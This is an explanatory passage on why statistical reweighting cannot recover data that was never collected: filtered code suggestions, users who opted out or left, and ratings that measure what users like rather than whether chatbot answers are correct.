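Weighting can make rare records count more, but it can't make up for records that don't exist. A code suggestion that a filter always hides has a propensity of zero, so its weight would be one divided by zero. The company could have shown a random 1% of these suggestions and given each result a weight of 100. Once data collection is over, it can only guess how users would have responded to the hidden ones, based on the suggestions that did appear.

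The same limit applies to people whose opinions were never collected. Some business customers have switched off the thumbs buttons, and some dissatisfied users left before anyone asked them. An analyst can reweight the remaining ratings to match the missing users' topics or ages, but this replaces their views with those of people who resemble them. A random sample of current users doesn't help either, because it excludes everyone who has left. The company would have to contact former users or limit its conclusions to the people it could have asked.

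A badly chosen question is even harder to correct. If an experiment has shown that the wording leads one in ten satisfied users to press thumbs-down by mistake, the analyst can divide a measured approval of 63% by 0.9 to recover the true 70%. But suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's answers and only 65% are correct. Perfect weights and a complete random sample will both give 80%, because both measure what users like. The company has to have someone check the answers to find out how many are correct.
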